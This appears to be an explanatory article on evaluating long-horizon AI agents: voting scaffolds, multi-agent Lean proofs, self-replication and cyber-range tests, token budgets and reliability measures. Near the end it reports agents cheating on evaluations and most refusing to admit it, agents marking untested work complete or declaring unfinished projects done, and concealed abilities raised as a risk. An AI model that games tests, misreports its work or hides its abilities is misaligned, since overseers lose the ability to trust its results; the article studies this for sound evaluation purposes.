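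In the harder versions, the researchers replaced some of the useful tools with ones that gave an error message, returned a useless value with no warning, or did a different job from the one the agent needed. They always left at least one working route to the answer.

With no tools replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 52%. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest. Silent failures did the most harm. Agents never passed an error message to another tool, but they passed on the value from a silently failing tool 42% of the time. A test of single steps would miss this weakness because the tester checks each result before setting the next step.

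Some of these failures look like low effort. With no tools replaced, GPT-5.4 ended 77% of its failed runs (excluding formatting errors) by saying it couldn't find the answer, even though the prompt stated that every question had one. To test whether low effort explained the failures on the harder versions, the researchers told agents to keep exploring whenever they tried to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times. Most models improved by less than five percentage points, even though the message also revealed that their answer was wrong. So stopping early was not the main obstacle in those versions.

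Choosing the next step badly seems to explain some of the failures better than forgetting does. A program could check whether each tool call produced something that a working route needed, without relying on a language model's opinion. In 78% of cases where an agent in a failed run made an unhelpful call, it had already found a tool that would have helped. That tool was often several searches back, so the agent may have lost track of it. But in 42.5% of cases, a useful tool appeared again in recent results after the agent had gone off course, and the agent still often failed to choose it.

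A low score on a test designed to measure planning can have a simpler cause than poor planning. GPT-5.4 Mini answered only 3% of the questions correctly, but this shows little about whether it could plan, because 52% of its tool calls were invalid. In some calls, for example, it supplied the wrong kind of input.

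## Adding outside structure, and what success with it shows

Developers often get an agent through a long job by adding software that does some of the managing for it. This can be worth doing even when nobody knows why the agent failed. It can also help a tester find the cause, because different repairs suit different faults.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Other reasons it might help |
|---|---|---|
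| Voting on each step, or checking it | Random errors | The agent gets more computation |
| A fresh context with written notes | A long record | The agent no longer sees its earlier mistakes, and the notes may serve as a plan |
| A check before the agent can exit | Early stopping | The check may remind the agent of something it forgot |
| A supplied plan | Poor orchestration | Each piece of work is smaller, and the plan may contain part of the answer |

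If an agent starts finishing its work once the software refuses its early exits, early stopping was probably part of the problem. This isn't certain because the added structure may also help in other ways, as the last column shows. A tester can strengthen the evidence by providing the side benefit without the repair. For voting, the tester would give the unaided agent the same amount of extra computation. For the exit check, the tester would show the agent the same reminder but let it stop early.

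Adding several repairs at once makes it much harder to identify why an agent fails. Suppose an agent completes 20% of its runs unaided, 25% with written notes, 25% with an exit check, and 70% with both. Testing the repairs only one at a time would suggest that neither helps much, while testing only the combination would show that it works but not whether the agent needed both parts. A tester needs all four conditions to see that the agent both loses track of its work and stops early.

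Testing every combination of four repairs would require 16 conditions. Starting with all four and removing one at a time requires fewer, but it can mislead when two repairs do the same job, since removing either one will then make no difference.

### MAKER: a million moves without a mistake

The most extreme use of outside structure so far is MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this system to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* mostly failed at eight or nine disks. MAKER ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers and was far from the best available at the time.

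MAKER makes each move as follows:

1. The software starts a new call to the model. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the run.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The software collects more replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
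5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong, and found that the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. In the tests behind the earlier dispute, models that had to produce the whole solution in one answer seemed to make more errors per move on larger puzzles. Choosing a move is apparently no harder with more disks, so those extra errors more likely came from the growing record, or from having to track the disks without a fresh statement of the position. The two sets of tests used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

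Most replies had an error rate of about one in 1,000. At that rate, a run of a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand mistakes.

### How voting removes errors

Let p be the chance that one reply is right. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies give the same answer, and that voting continues until one answer leads by k votes.

If the right answer wins after the wrong one has received w votes, the right answer has w + k votes. Any particular sequence of votes that ends this way has the probability

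pʷ⁺ᵏ · (1 − p)ʷ.

Now turn every right vote in that sequence into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer wins instead, and this sequence has the probability

(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ · pʷ.

Dividing the first expression by the second gives (p / (1 − p))ᵏ, whatever the value of w. The right answer is therefore that many times as likely to win as the wrong one, and

chance that the vote is right = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

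With 99% accuracy and a lead of three, the odds of choosing the right move are 99³ to one, or about 970,000 to one. That still means about one mistake per million moves, so the chance of solving this puzzle without a mistake is only 34%. A lead of four raises the chance to 99%. Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds by another 99, so the lead needed grows very slowly as the job gets longer.

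| Error rate of one reply | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Voting works this well only when the steps are small. If a call has to produce many moves, a mistake in any of them makes the whole reply wrong. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a model with 99% accuracy per move would cost about twice as much to run with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000.

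Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its accuracy to 23%. If voting doesn't help, there is reason to suspect that the agent makes the same mistake each time.

Even in this very uniform puzzle, some mistakes recurred. In the full run, the model's first two replies were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues had earlier checked 10,000 moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times, but with so few errors they would have expected none, and the check was too small to reveal a rare troublesome move.

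Discarding suspect replies mattered mainly because long replies tended to cluster on the same moves, where a few replies with the same mistake could have won the vote. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time, usually because the model had begun to reason in circles, but there were too few of them to affect the average much.

Whole jobs are harder to vote on than single moves because two good reports or programs are rarely identical, so software can't simply count matching answers. Failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at customer service tasks for a shop, and succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. If every task had offered the same 61% chance, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 2% of them. GPT-4o must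 have handled some tasks almost every time and failed others much more often. Repeated attempts do little for tasks that the model nearly always fails.

### What people gave MAKER

The obvious objection to MAKER is that people planned the solution. They put a complete strategy in every prompt, decided that each step would be one move, and specified what information to pass on. GPT-4.1 mini only had to apply a rule to a position. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can do the same thing perfectly.

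They chose this design to test execution separately from what they call insight, the ability to work out how to solve a problem. Supplying the strategy may have helped less than it seems, since it is the one models suggest most often when asked to solve the puzzle themselves. The division into steps probably helped more. In Tower of Hanoi, the current position and the last move contain everything needed to choose the next move. But an engineer fixing a large program usually has to know why earlier attempts failed, and that doesn't fit into a short description of the program's present state.

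MAKER is therefore excellent evidence that random errors don't have to limit the length of a job, if someone can divide it into small steps whose answers software can compare. It shows little about whether a model can find such a division. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test this with a version in which some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals, and report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

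### Handing work from one session to the next

Software developers use less rigid structures, which leave more decisions to the model. Anthropic calls this kind of scaffold a harness. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent on a long project to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. The comparison holds because a large project rarely fits in one context window, and each new session starts with an empty one.

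A published summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists three common failures. An agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving broken code with no explanation. An agent in a later session saw that much of the work existed and declared the project finished. Agents marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

Anthropic had one agent turn the product description into a list of tasks. A second agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session to read. According to Public Notes' *TL;DR*, the first agent also wrote a setup script, started a progress log and saved an initial version of the code.

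Here people decided there should be a list, but the model wrote it. Success with this setup is much better evidence of planning ability than MAKER's success, because the instruction to make a list would suit almost any software project. It is poor evidence about which fault mattered most, because the list helps with planning and exposes unfinished work, the log makes up for lost memory, and the rule of one feature at a time keeps each session short.

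In March 2026, Anthropic described a newer design with separate agents for planning, building and evaluating, which built complete web applications over several hours. The separate evaluator addresses another weakness. A summary called *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* explains that models tend to be overconfident about their own work, especially in matters of taste such as visual design.

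Some repairs stop being useful when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it was close to its context limit, so Anthropic made the harness start a fresh context. This repair was no longer useful with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses it to illustrate how assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated. Early stopping has not disappeared, however. Greenblatt still needed exit checks for Opus 4.5 on harder jobs, and Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for when the newest model ends its turn before the work is done. A tester should remove old repairs from time to time to see whether the agent still needs them.

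### Two very large proofs

The most impressive results with teams of agents come from mathematics. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check, with every step spelled out. All three projects below used the language Lean.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Dozens of agents, running a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the formal version in 11 days.

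The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describes this platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which of these still needed a proof.

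This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the agents had the mathematical ability but couldn't coordinate without help, though Prove2Me fixed several problems at once. Besides tracking the work, it made Lean run faster and let agents search for earlier results in ordinary language. The later attempt could also reuse work from the failed ones, which supplied about 7% of the substantive code in the final proof.

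The agents had help from people beyond the platform. Mathematicians had already published the simplified version of Wiles's proof that the agents followed. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, also occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with much of this help removed. A team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 formalized the theorem in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. One lead agent divided the work among the other 999.

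The team still started with a good deal:

- a list of 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it
- the definitions that those statements needed, and a one-sentence sketch of the route
- 47 smaller results that the earlier project had already proved
- the division into one lead and 999 helpers
- 19 automatic messages that told the lead how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going.

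The agents had to find the steps between the milestones, assign them and combine the results, so this run shows real orchestration. It doesn't show how much better Fable 5.2 is at orchestration than the earlier model, because the number of agents, the tools and the starting material changed too. The reminders also make the run a poor test of whether the lead would have kept working unprompted.

The third project, a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, was larger. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the formal version. People gave the agents an initial blueprint with about a hundred milestones. *The Classification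 of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

| | Fermat, first project | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from one researcher | Automatic reminders only | Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom |

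To formalize the classification, the team had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, one of which required proving an important theorem a different way. The supplied plan was therefore partly wrong, and the people and agents had to repair it as they worked.

### What the proof checker contributed

The first Fermat proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, about 30 would be wrong, and the chance of a flawless proof would be practically zero. Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step, so the agent can try again before anyone builds on that step.

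A checker is also much more powerful than a vote. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, but a checker can identify it even if it turns up only once. An agent that finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one in 50 attempts, and Lean can verify it. The agents can also use each other's results without trusting each other.

Lean can't determine whether a theorem is useful, who should prove it, or whether its wording means what people intended. To address the last problem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as stated in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

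The early Fermat attempts also used Lean and failed, so a perfect checker was not enough without a way to keep track of the work. Prove2Me might also have been of little use without the checker, because a shared list of finished theorems would be dangerous if some of them were false. Few other jobs have a comparable checker. Tests can catch many faults in a program, but passing them doesn't prove that the program is right, and no such tests exist for a business strategy.

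### When more agents don't help

Teams of agents have done badly in many other settings. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven systems that combine several agents, and identified 14 kinds of failure, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares for three broad groups:

- 42% came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop.
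- 37% came from poor coordination, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it.
- 21% came from missing or faulty checks on the results.

These percentages describe how teams fail, and a single agent might have failed the same tasks for other reasons. They rest on labels given to finished runs, which are weak evidence of cause. But the early version of the study also tried two remedies, clearer roles and better orchestration. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that neither was enough.

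Cemri and colleagues also predicted that some of these failures would remain even with better models, unless the organisation improved too. The second Fermat run suggests that newer models can provide some of that organisation themselves, at least when they have a perfect checker and a list of milestones.

Comparisons between teams of agents and single agents are more informative when both get the same total computation. Kim and colleagues compared them this way in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), testing 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. On web browsing, where agents can explore different pages at once, a team without a leader did 9.2% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each choice restricts the next, every team design did 39% to 70% worse. Teams whose agents worked separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17-fold.

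Part of the reason is that under a fixed budget, each agent in a team has less to use for its own work, and messages use up some of that. MAKER also handled a strictly sequential task, but its agents never had to discuss anything, and Meyerson and colleagues made more than three million calls. The two results are compatible, because dividing sequential work among agents can succeed if each one gets everything it needs in a short message and there is money for repeated attempts.

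Newer models show a similar pattern on software. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, once alone and once leading a team with up to five helpers at a time. The score is the share of tests the finished application passed.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Cost per app alone | Cost per app as a team |
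|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the improvement for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. That gain may have come from the extra computation, since the same model working alone at maximum effort scored higher than the medium-effort team, though it cost more and took three times as long. Most of the teams' extra expense came from every helper rereading the product description and its own working notes at each call. The teams didn't reliably save time. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Sol's team was faster than the single agent, but Opus 5.5's team took 174 minutes, compared with 75 for the single agent.

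The mathematical projects cost much more. The second Fermat run used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first. At the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that comes to about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read.

Large teams of agents can also overload their equipment. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. A tester who saw only the unfinished work could have wrongly blamed poor coordination. Anthropic then gave each agent a separate virtual machine.

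### When added memory does harm

Notes and memory are the usual remedies for a long record, but they don't always work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The researchers estimated that the tasks would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted every task three times with an ordinary loop of reasoning and action, and three times with a scaffold that added a memory of earlier events.

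The researchers divided each task into three to six parts, weighted by importance, and scored the share completed. On long tasks, the memory scaffold lowered this score or left it unchanged for all ten models. Writing, storing and reading back a memory takes up steps and context, and it may bring back information that no longer matters. The result is good evidence against expecting a general memory to help, but not against Anthropic's progress files or the Prove2Me tree, which record what is finished and what remains.

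How much scores fell with task length also depended on the type of work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so a memory scaffold could do little to reduce the decline there.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, where an agent stops making coherent progress. They detected these by a sudden increase in the variety of tools used within five steps. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. But an agent that moves from reading files to fixing and testing them will also use a wider variety of tools, so some of these meltdowns may have been ordinary changes of activity.

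A bad plan can harm an agent's performance more than a bad memory. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the Python agents did much worse when another agent designed the software first. So when a repair such as an added plan fails, the tester has to check whether the repair was good before ruling out the fault it was meant to fix.

### Whose capability is it?

When an agent succeeds with outside help, the whole system produced the success, including any people who directed the agent. How much of the success we can credit to the model depends on what the rest of the system did.

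One way to tell how much the structure contributes is to keep it and change the model. MAKER needed only a small model, and Meyerson and colleagues' tests of single moves suggest that several others would have worked, so most of the achievement lies in the structure. The experts' plans for web agents, however, left most of the difficulty to the model, since GPT-5-nano still failed nearly two thirds of the tasks with them.

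The tester can also keep the same model and change who supplies the structure. In the Fermat case, the tester would ask the agents to write their own list of milestones from the published proof, then give that list to a new team with the same tools and budget. If the new team did as well as the one with the supplied list, choosing the milestones would be within the model's ability. If it did much worse, the model could not yet choose good milestones reliably. The tester would need to try several lists, because any one could be unusually good or bad.

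It also matters whether the structure was made for one task. A database, a task list and a rule against leaving early can serve thousands of jobs, and any user can install them. An agent that succeeds with these will probably succeed on other jobs of the same kind. A strategy for Tower of Hanoi is useful only for that puzzle, so a person will have to write another for the next one. A list of milestones derived from a finished proof is similarly limited, because nobody has such a list for an unsolved problem.

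Testers can also measure the amount of human work. They can record how long people spent preparing the plan, how often they stepped in and what they said, and report this with the result. It takes seconds to type an instruction to finish a certain theorem soon, but the instruction may reflect years of training in mathematics. Running the project again with a manager who doesn't know the subject would show how much that training contributed.

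## Deciding what the agent is capable of

The same results can support different statements about what an agent can do. Suppose an agent passes each step of a task 98% of the time. It completes 30% of whole tasks when a user just types in a request, 55% when evaluators give it better tools and a larger budget, and 80% when a person also supplies a plan. Someone who reports that this agent "can do the job" could be referring to any of these four results.

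| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does the job by default | Whole tasks, with the settings ordinary users have | Whether better tools or prompts would help |
| The agent can do the job with good elicitation | Whole tasks, after evaluators have worked to get the model's best performance | How often ordinary users would get the same result |
| The agent can do the job within a supplied structure | Whole tasks, with the plan or checks described | Whether the model could manage without them |
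| Passing the steps suggests the job may be within reach | Tests of each step | Whether anyone can make the steps work together |

A claim based only on the steps is a prediction, while the other three describe observed results. Elicitation and structure differ in degree, but it makes sense to count a larger budget or a general instruction to check the work as elicitation, and a plan written for one task as structure.

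### Which claim matters to whom

A company that wants to use an agent needs to know what the agent does, either by default or within a structure the company can install. If the company overestimates the agent, mistakes reach its customers. If it underestimates the agent, it pays people for work the agent could have done. The acceptable failure rate depends on whether anyone checks the output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

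Buyers also need to know the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five works, each success costs $50, plus the cost of finding out which attempt worked. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems on security tasks, proposed this measure in joint work with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the cost per success fell at first as the budget for each attempt grew, because more attempts succeeded, then rose because the extra money went on attempts that had already gone wrong.

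Forecasters care more about what models can do with good elicitation, and how fast that is changing. Results on individual steps give them an early sign of what models may be able to do next. A forecast that is too low leaves governments and companies little time to prepare, while one that is too high wastes their effort and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Forecasters also can't assume that a new model will do everything the old one did. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

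Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need to know the most that a determined person could get from a model. Default performance is a poor guide to this because that person may spend a lot, build a special scaffold and supply a plan. If evaluators miss a real danger, a company may release a model without adequate safeguards. This is usually worse than a false alarm, which delays a useful product and draws safety work away from real problems. Evaluators therefore have good reason to act on weaker evidence than a buyer would, but they should still describe that evidence accurately.

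### Component tests in safety evaluations

Some dangerous tasks are too long, too risky or too expensive to test in full, so evaluators test their parts. RepliBench (2025), from AISI, has 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help. The tests cover getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), getting computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to that computing power.

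AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of these tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did well on the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, but struggled with the later ones.

An average of 60% gives little idea of how often a model would complete the whole sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. If its chances were 95%, 85%, 40% and 20%, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only 6% of the time. A real attempt would also be harder than the tests, which are simplified, because the model would have to avoid detection, though it might be able to retry a failed stage. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed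 in real conditions.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) gets more information from failures by dividing long tasks into milestones and measuring how much help an agent needs to pass them. Help can be expressed in bits. If a person has to pick the right action from eight that the agent proposes, the choice supplies three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of eight. An agent that needs three bits of help in total is much closer to success than one that needs a person to write every command, though both fail the task when working alone. This measure is particularly useful for assessing misuse, because a person using the model could supply the help, but it doesn't show how much expertise that person would need.

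Failing a component can be stronger evidence than passing one. If a task is impossible without a certain step, and an agent can't do that step despite good elicitation, the agent can't do the task alone. But an agent that passes every component may still be unable to combine them. AISI's December 2025 report describes models that had learned to find the pieces of a DNA design but often failed to put them together in the right order.

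Such failures may not last. The same report described a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an agent tries to break into. AISI scored its nine stages separately, and models had low success rates on the second and third. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete another AISI range, The Last Ones, from start to finish. That range simulates a small, weakly defended company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

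AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest one in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Nobody had planted a way into the network, so the models had to find their own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

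This is direct evidence that the models can combine the steps, so the claim no longer depends on component tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes three limits on this evidence. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what the public can do with the released version. A real attacker would also have to avoid the defenders, so this task is only part of a larger one. Even with 12 successes out of 12, the true success rate could be 78%.

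AISI also continued to track narrower cyber tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. There are enough narrow tasks to measure a trend, whereas a cyber range mainly shows whether a model can complete one large job.

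In November 2025, METR used a set of software tasks to assess the risk that models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive independently of people. Earlier agents had generally done better on METR's well-specified tasks than on messier real work, so METR treated the time horizon measured on these tasks as a rough upper limit on what the models could do in practice. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Both figures were below 20 hours, the level under which METR considered the risk low.

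That argument is reasonable only if real work remains harder for agents than the tests and progress keeps to the trend. The argument also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR could not verify, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. The margin was not large. METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models, but by May 2026 its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours.

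### Checking that the agent had a fair chance

A low score is evidence of low capability only if the agent had a fair chance to do better, which depends partly on its scaffold. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and design of an agent for cyber tasks, which raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed.

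The model developer's own scaffold isn't always the best choice. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to have a horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, far below its result in METR's. The task sets differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but METR suspects that Codex suits a different style of work. Evaluators can also tune a scaffold so closely to the test that the score no longer applies to other tasks. To avoid this, METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then runs the agent on a separate set.

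A small token budget can create what looks like a composition gap. Suppose each of ten steps takes a million tokens and the limit is two million per run. The agent will pass a separate test of each step but run out of tokens a fifth of the way through the whole task. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a task would take a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

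The token budget can greatly affect reported capability. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, leading models could complete tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend in task length over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A forecaster therefore needs to know what budget was used to measure a trend as well as a single score.

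Testers can check whether a token budget is large enough by measuring success at several limits. If the success rate is still rising at the largest one, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. If it has levelled off, lack of tokens is probably not the problem. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the average run at the higher limit cost around $10. But METR saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million tokens for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks, and on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

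Some ways of using a bigger budget also change the claim being made about the agent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models 5 to 30 million tokens, replaced the older part of a long record with a summary, and let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run. Allowing many submissions is fair if the real task provides feedback, as it does when a password either works or fails, but it overstates the agent's ability if a user would have to act on the first answer.

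AISI usually runs each task ten times, compared with METR's six, but cost limits the number of runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one leading model once through GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost $2,829, so eight runs would cost more than $22,000. The article also reports a 33-fold spread in cost between agent setups on identical tasks, so a cheaper scaffold may allow many more runs.

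High scores need checking too, because agents cheat. METR had a language model look for cheating in 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It flagged 27 runs, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Some tasks were also faulty, which could make GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look less capable than it was. How METR treated these runs and tasks changed the result considerably.

| Treatment of the results | Estimated 50% horizon |
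|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success, seven faulty tasks removed | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

Counting cheating as failure is clearly right for most purposes. Removing the faulty tasks is harder to judge, because METR looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed, and so would have missed faults that make a task too easy.

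Testers have to read the records of an agent's runs, including the successful ones, because asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI found cheating by all five leading models it checked in its cyber tests, and that most of them refused to admit it when questioned. Greenblatt had found that Claude models usually admitted leaving work unfinished, but testers can't expect the same honesty from every model about every fault.

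### Success in every attempt

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of them has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all k attempts pass^k, and the chance of succeeding on at least one of them pass@k. The same agent can look much more capable when measured by pass@k than by pass^k.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
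|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |

The chance of at least one success matters when someone can recognise a good result and ignore the rest. This is often true of an attacker, who needs only one attempt to work, and of a mathematician with a proof checker. The chance of succeeding every time matters to a business that lets an agent issue refunds. An agent has to succeed on about 98.7% of attempts to have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row.

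The 43% figure is right only if every task is equally difficult for the agent. When some tasks are harder than others, as they were for GPT-4o in the shop's customer service test, the true figure is higher. Testers therefore have to calculate the measure for each task and then average the results.

Evaluators also need a fair way to estimate, from a limited number of runs, the chance that an agent would pass a task eight times out of eight. Suppose it passes nine of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. Raising the 90% pass rate to the eighth power gives 43% instead. Both estimates are rough for a single task, but averaged over many tasks, the first method gives the right answer, while the second tends to be too high.

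Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as more than repeated success. They took their definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four parts:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same results, in similar ways and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
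- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on customer service tasks from τ-bench, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability over that period, and on GAIA reliability hardly improved. The models handled broken tools well but were often sensitive to changes in the wording of a request. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

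The finding on consistency needs careful reading because of how the researchers scored it. If p is the share of runs in which an agent passes a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

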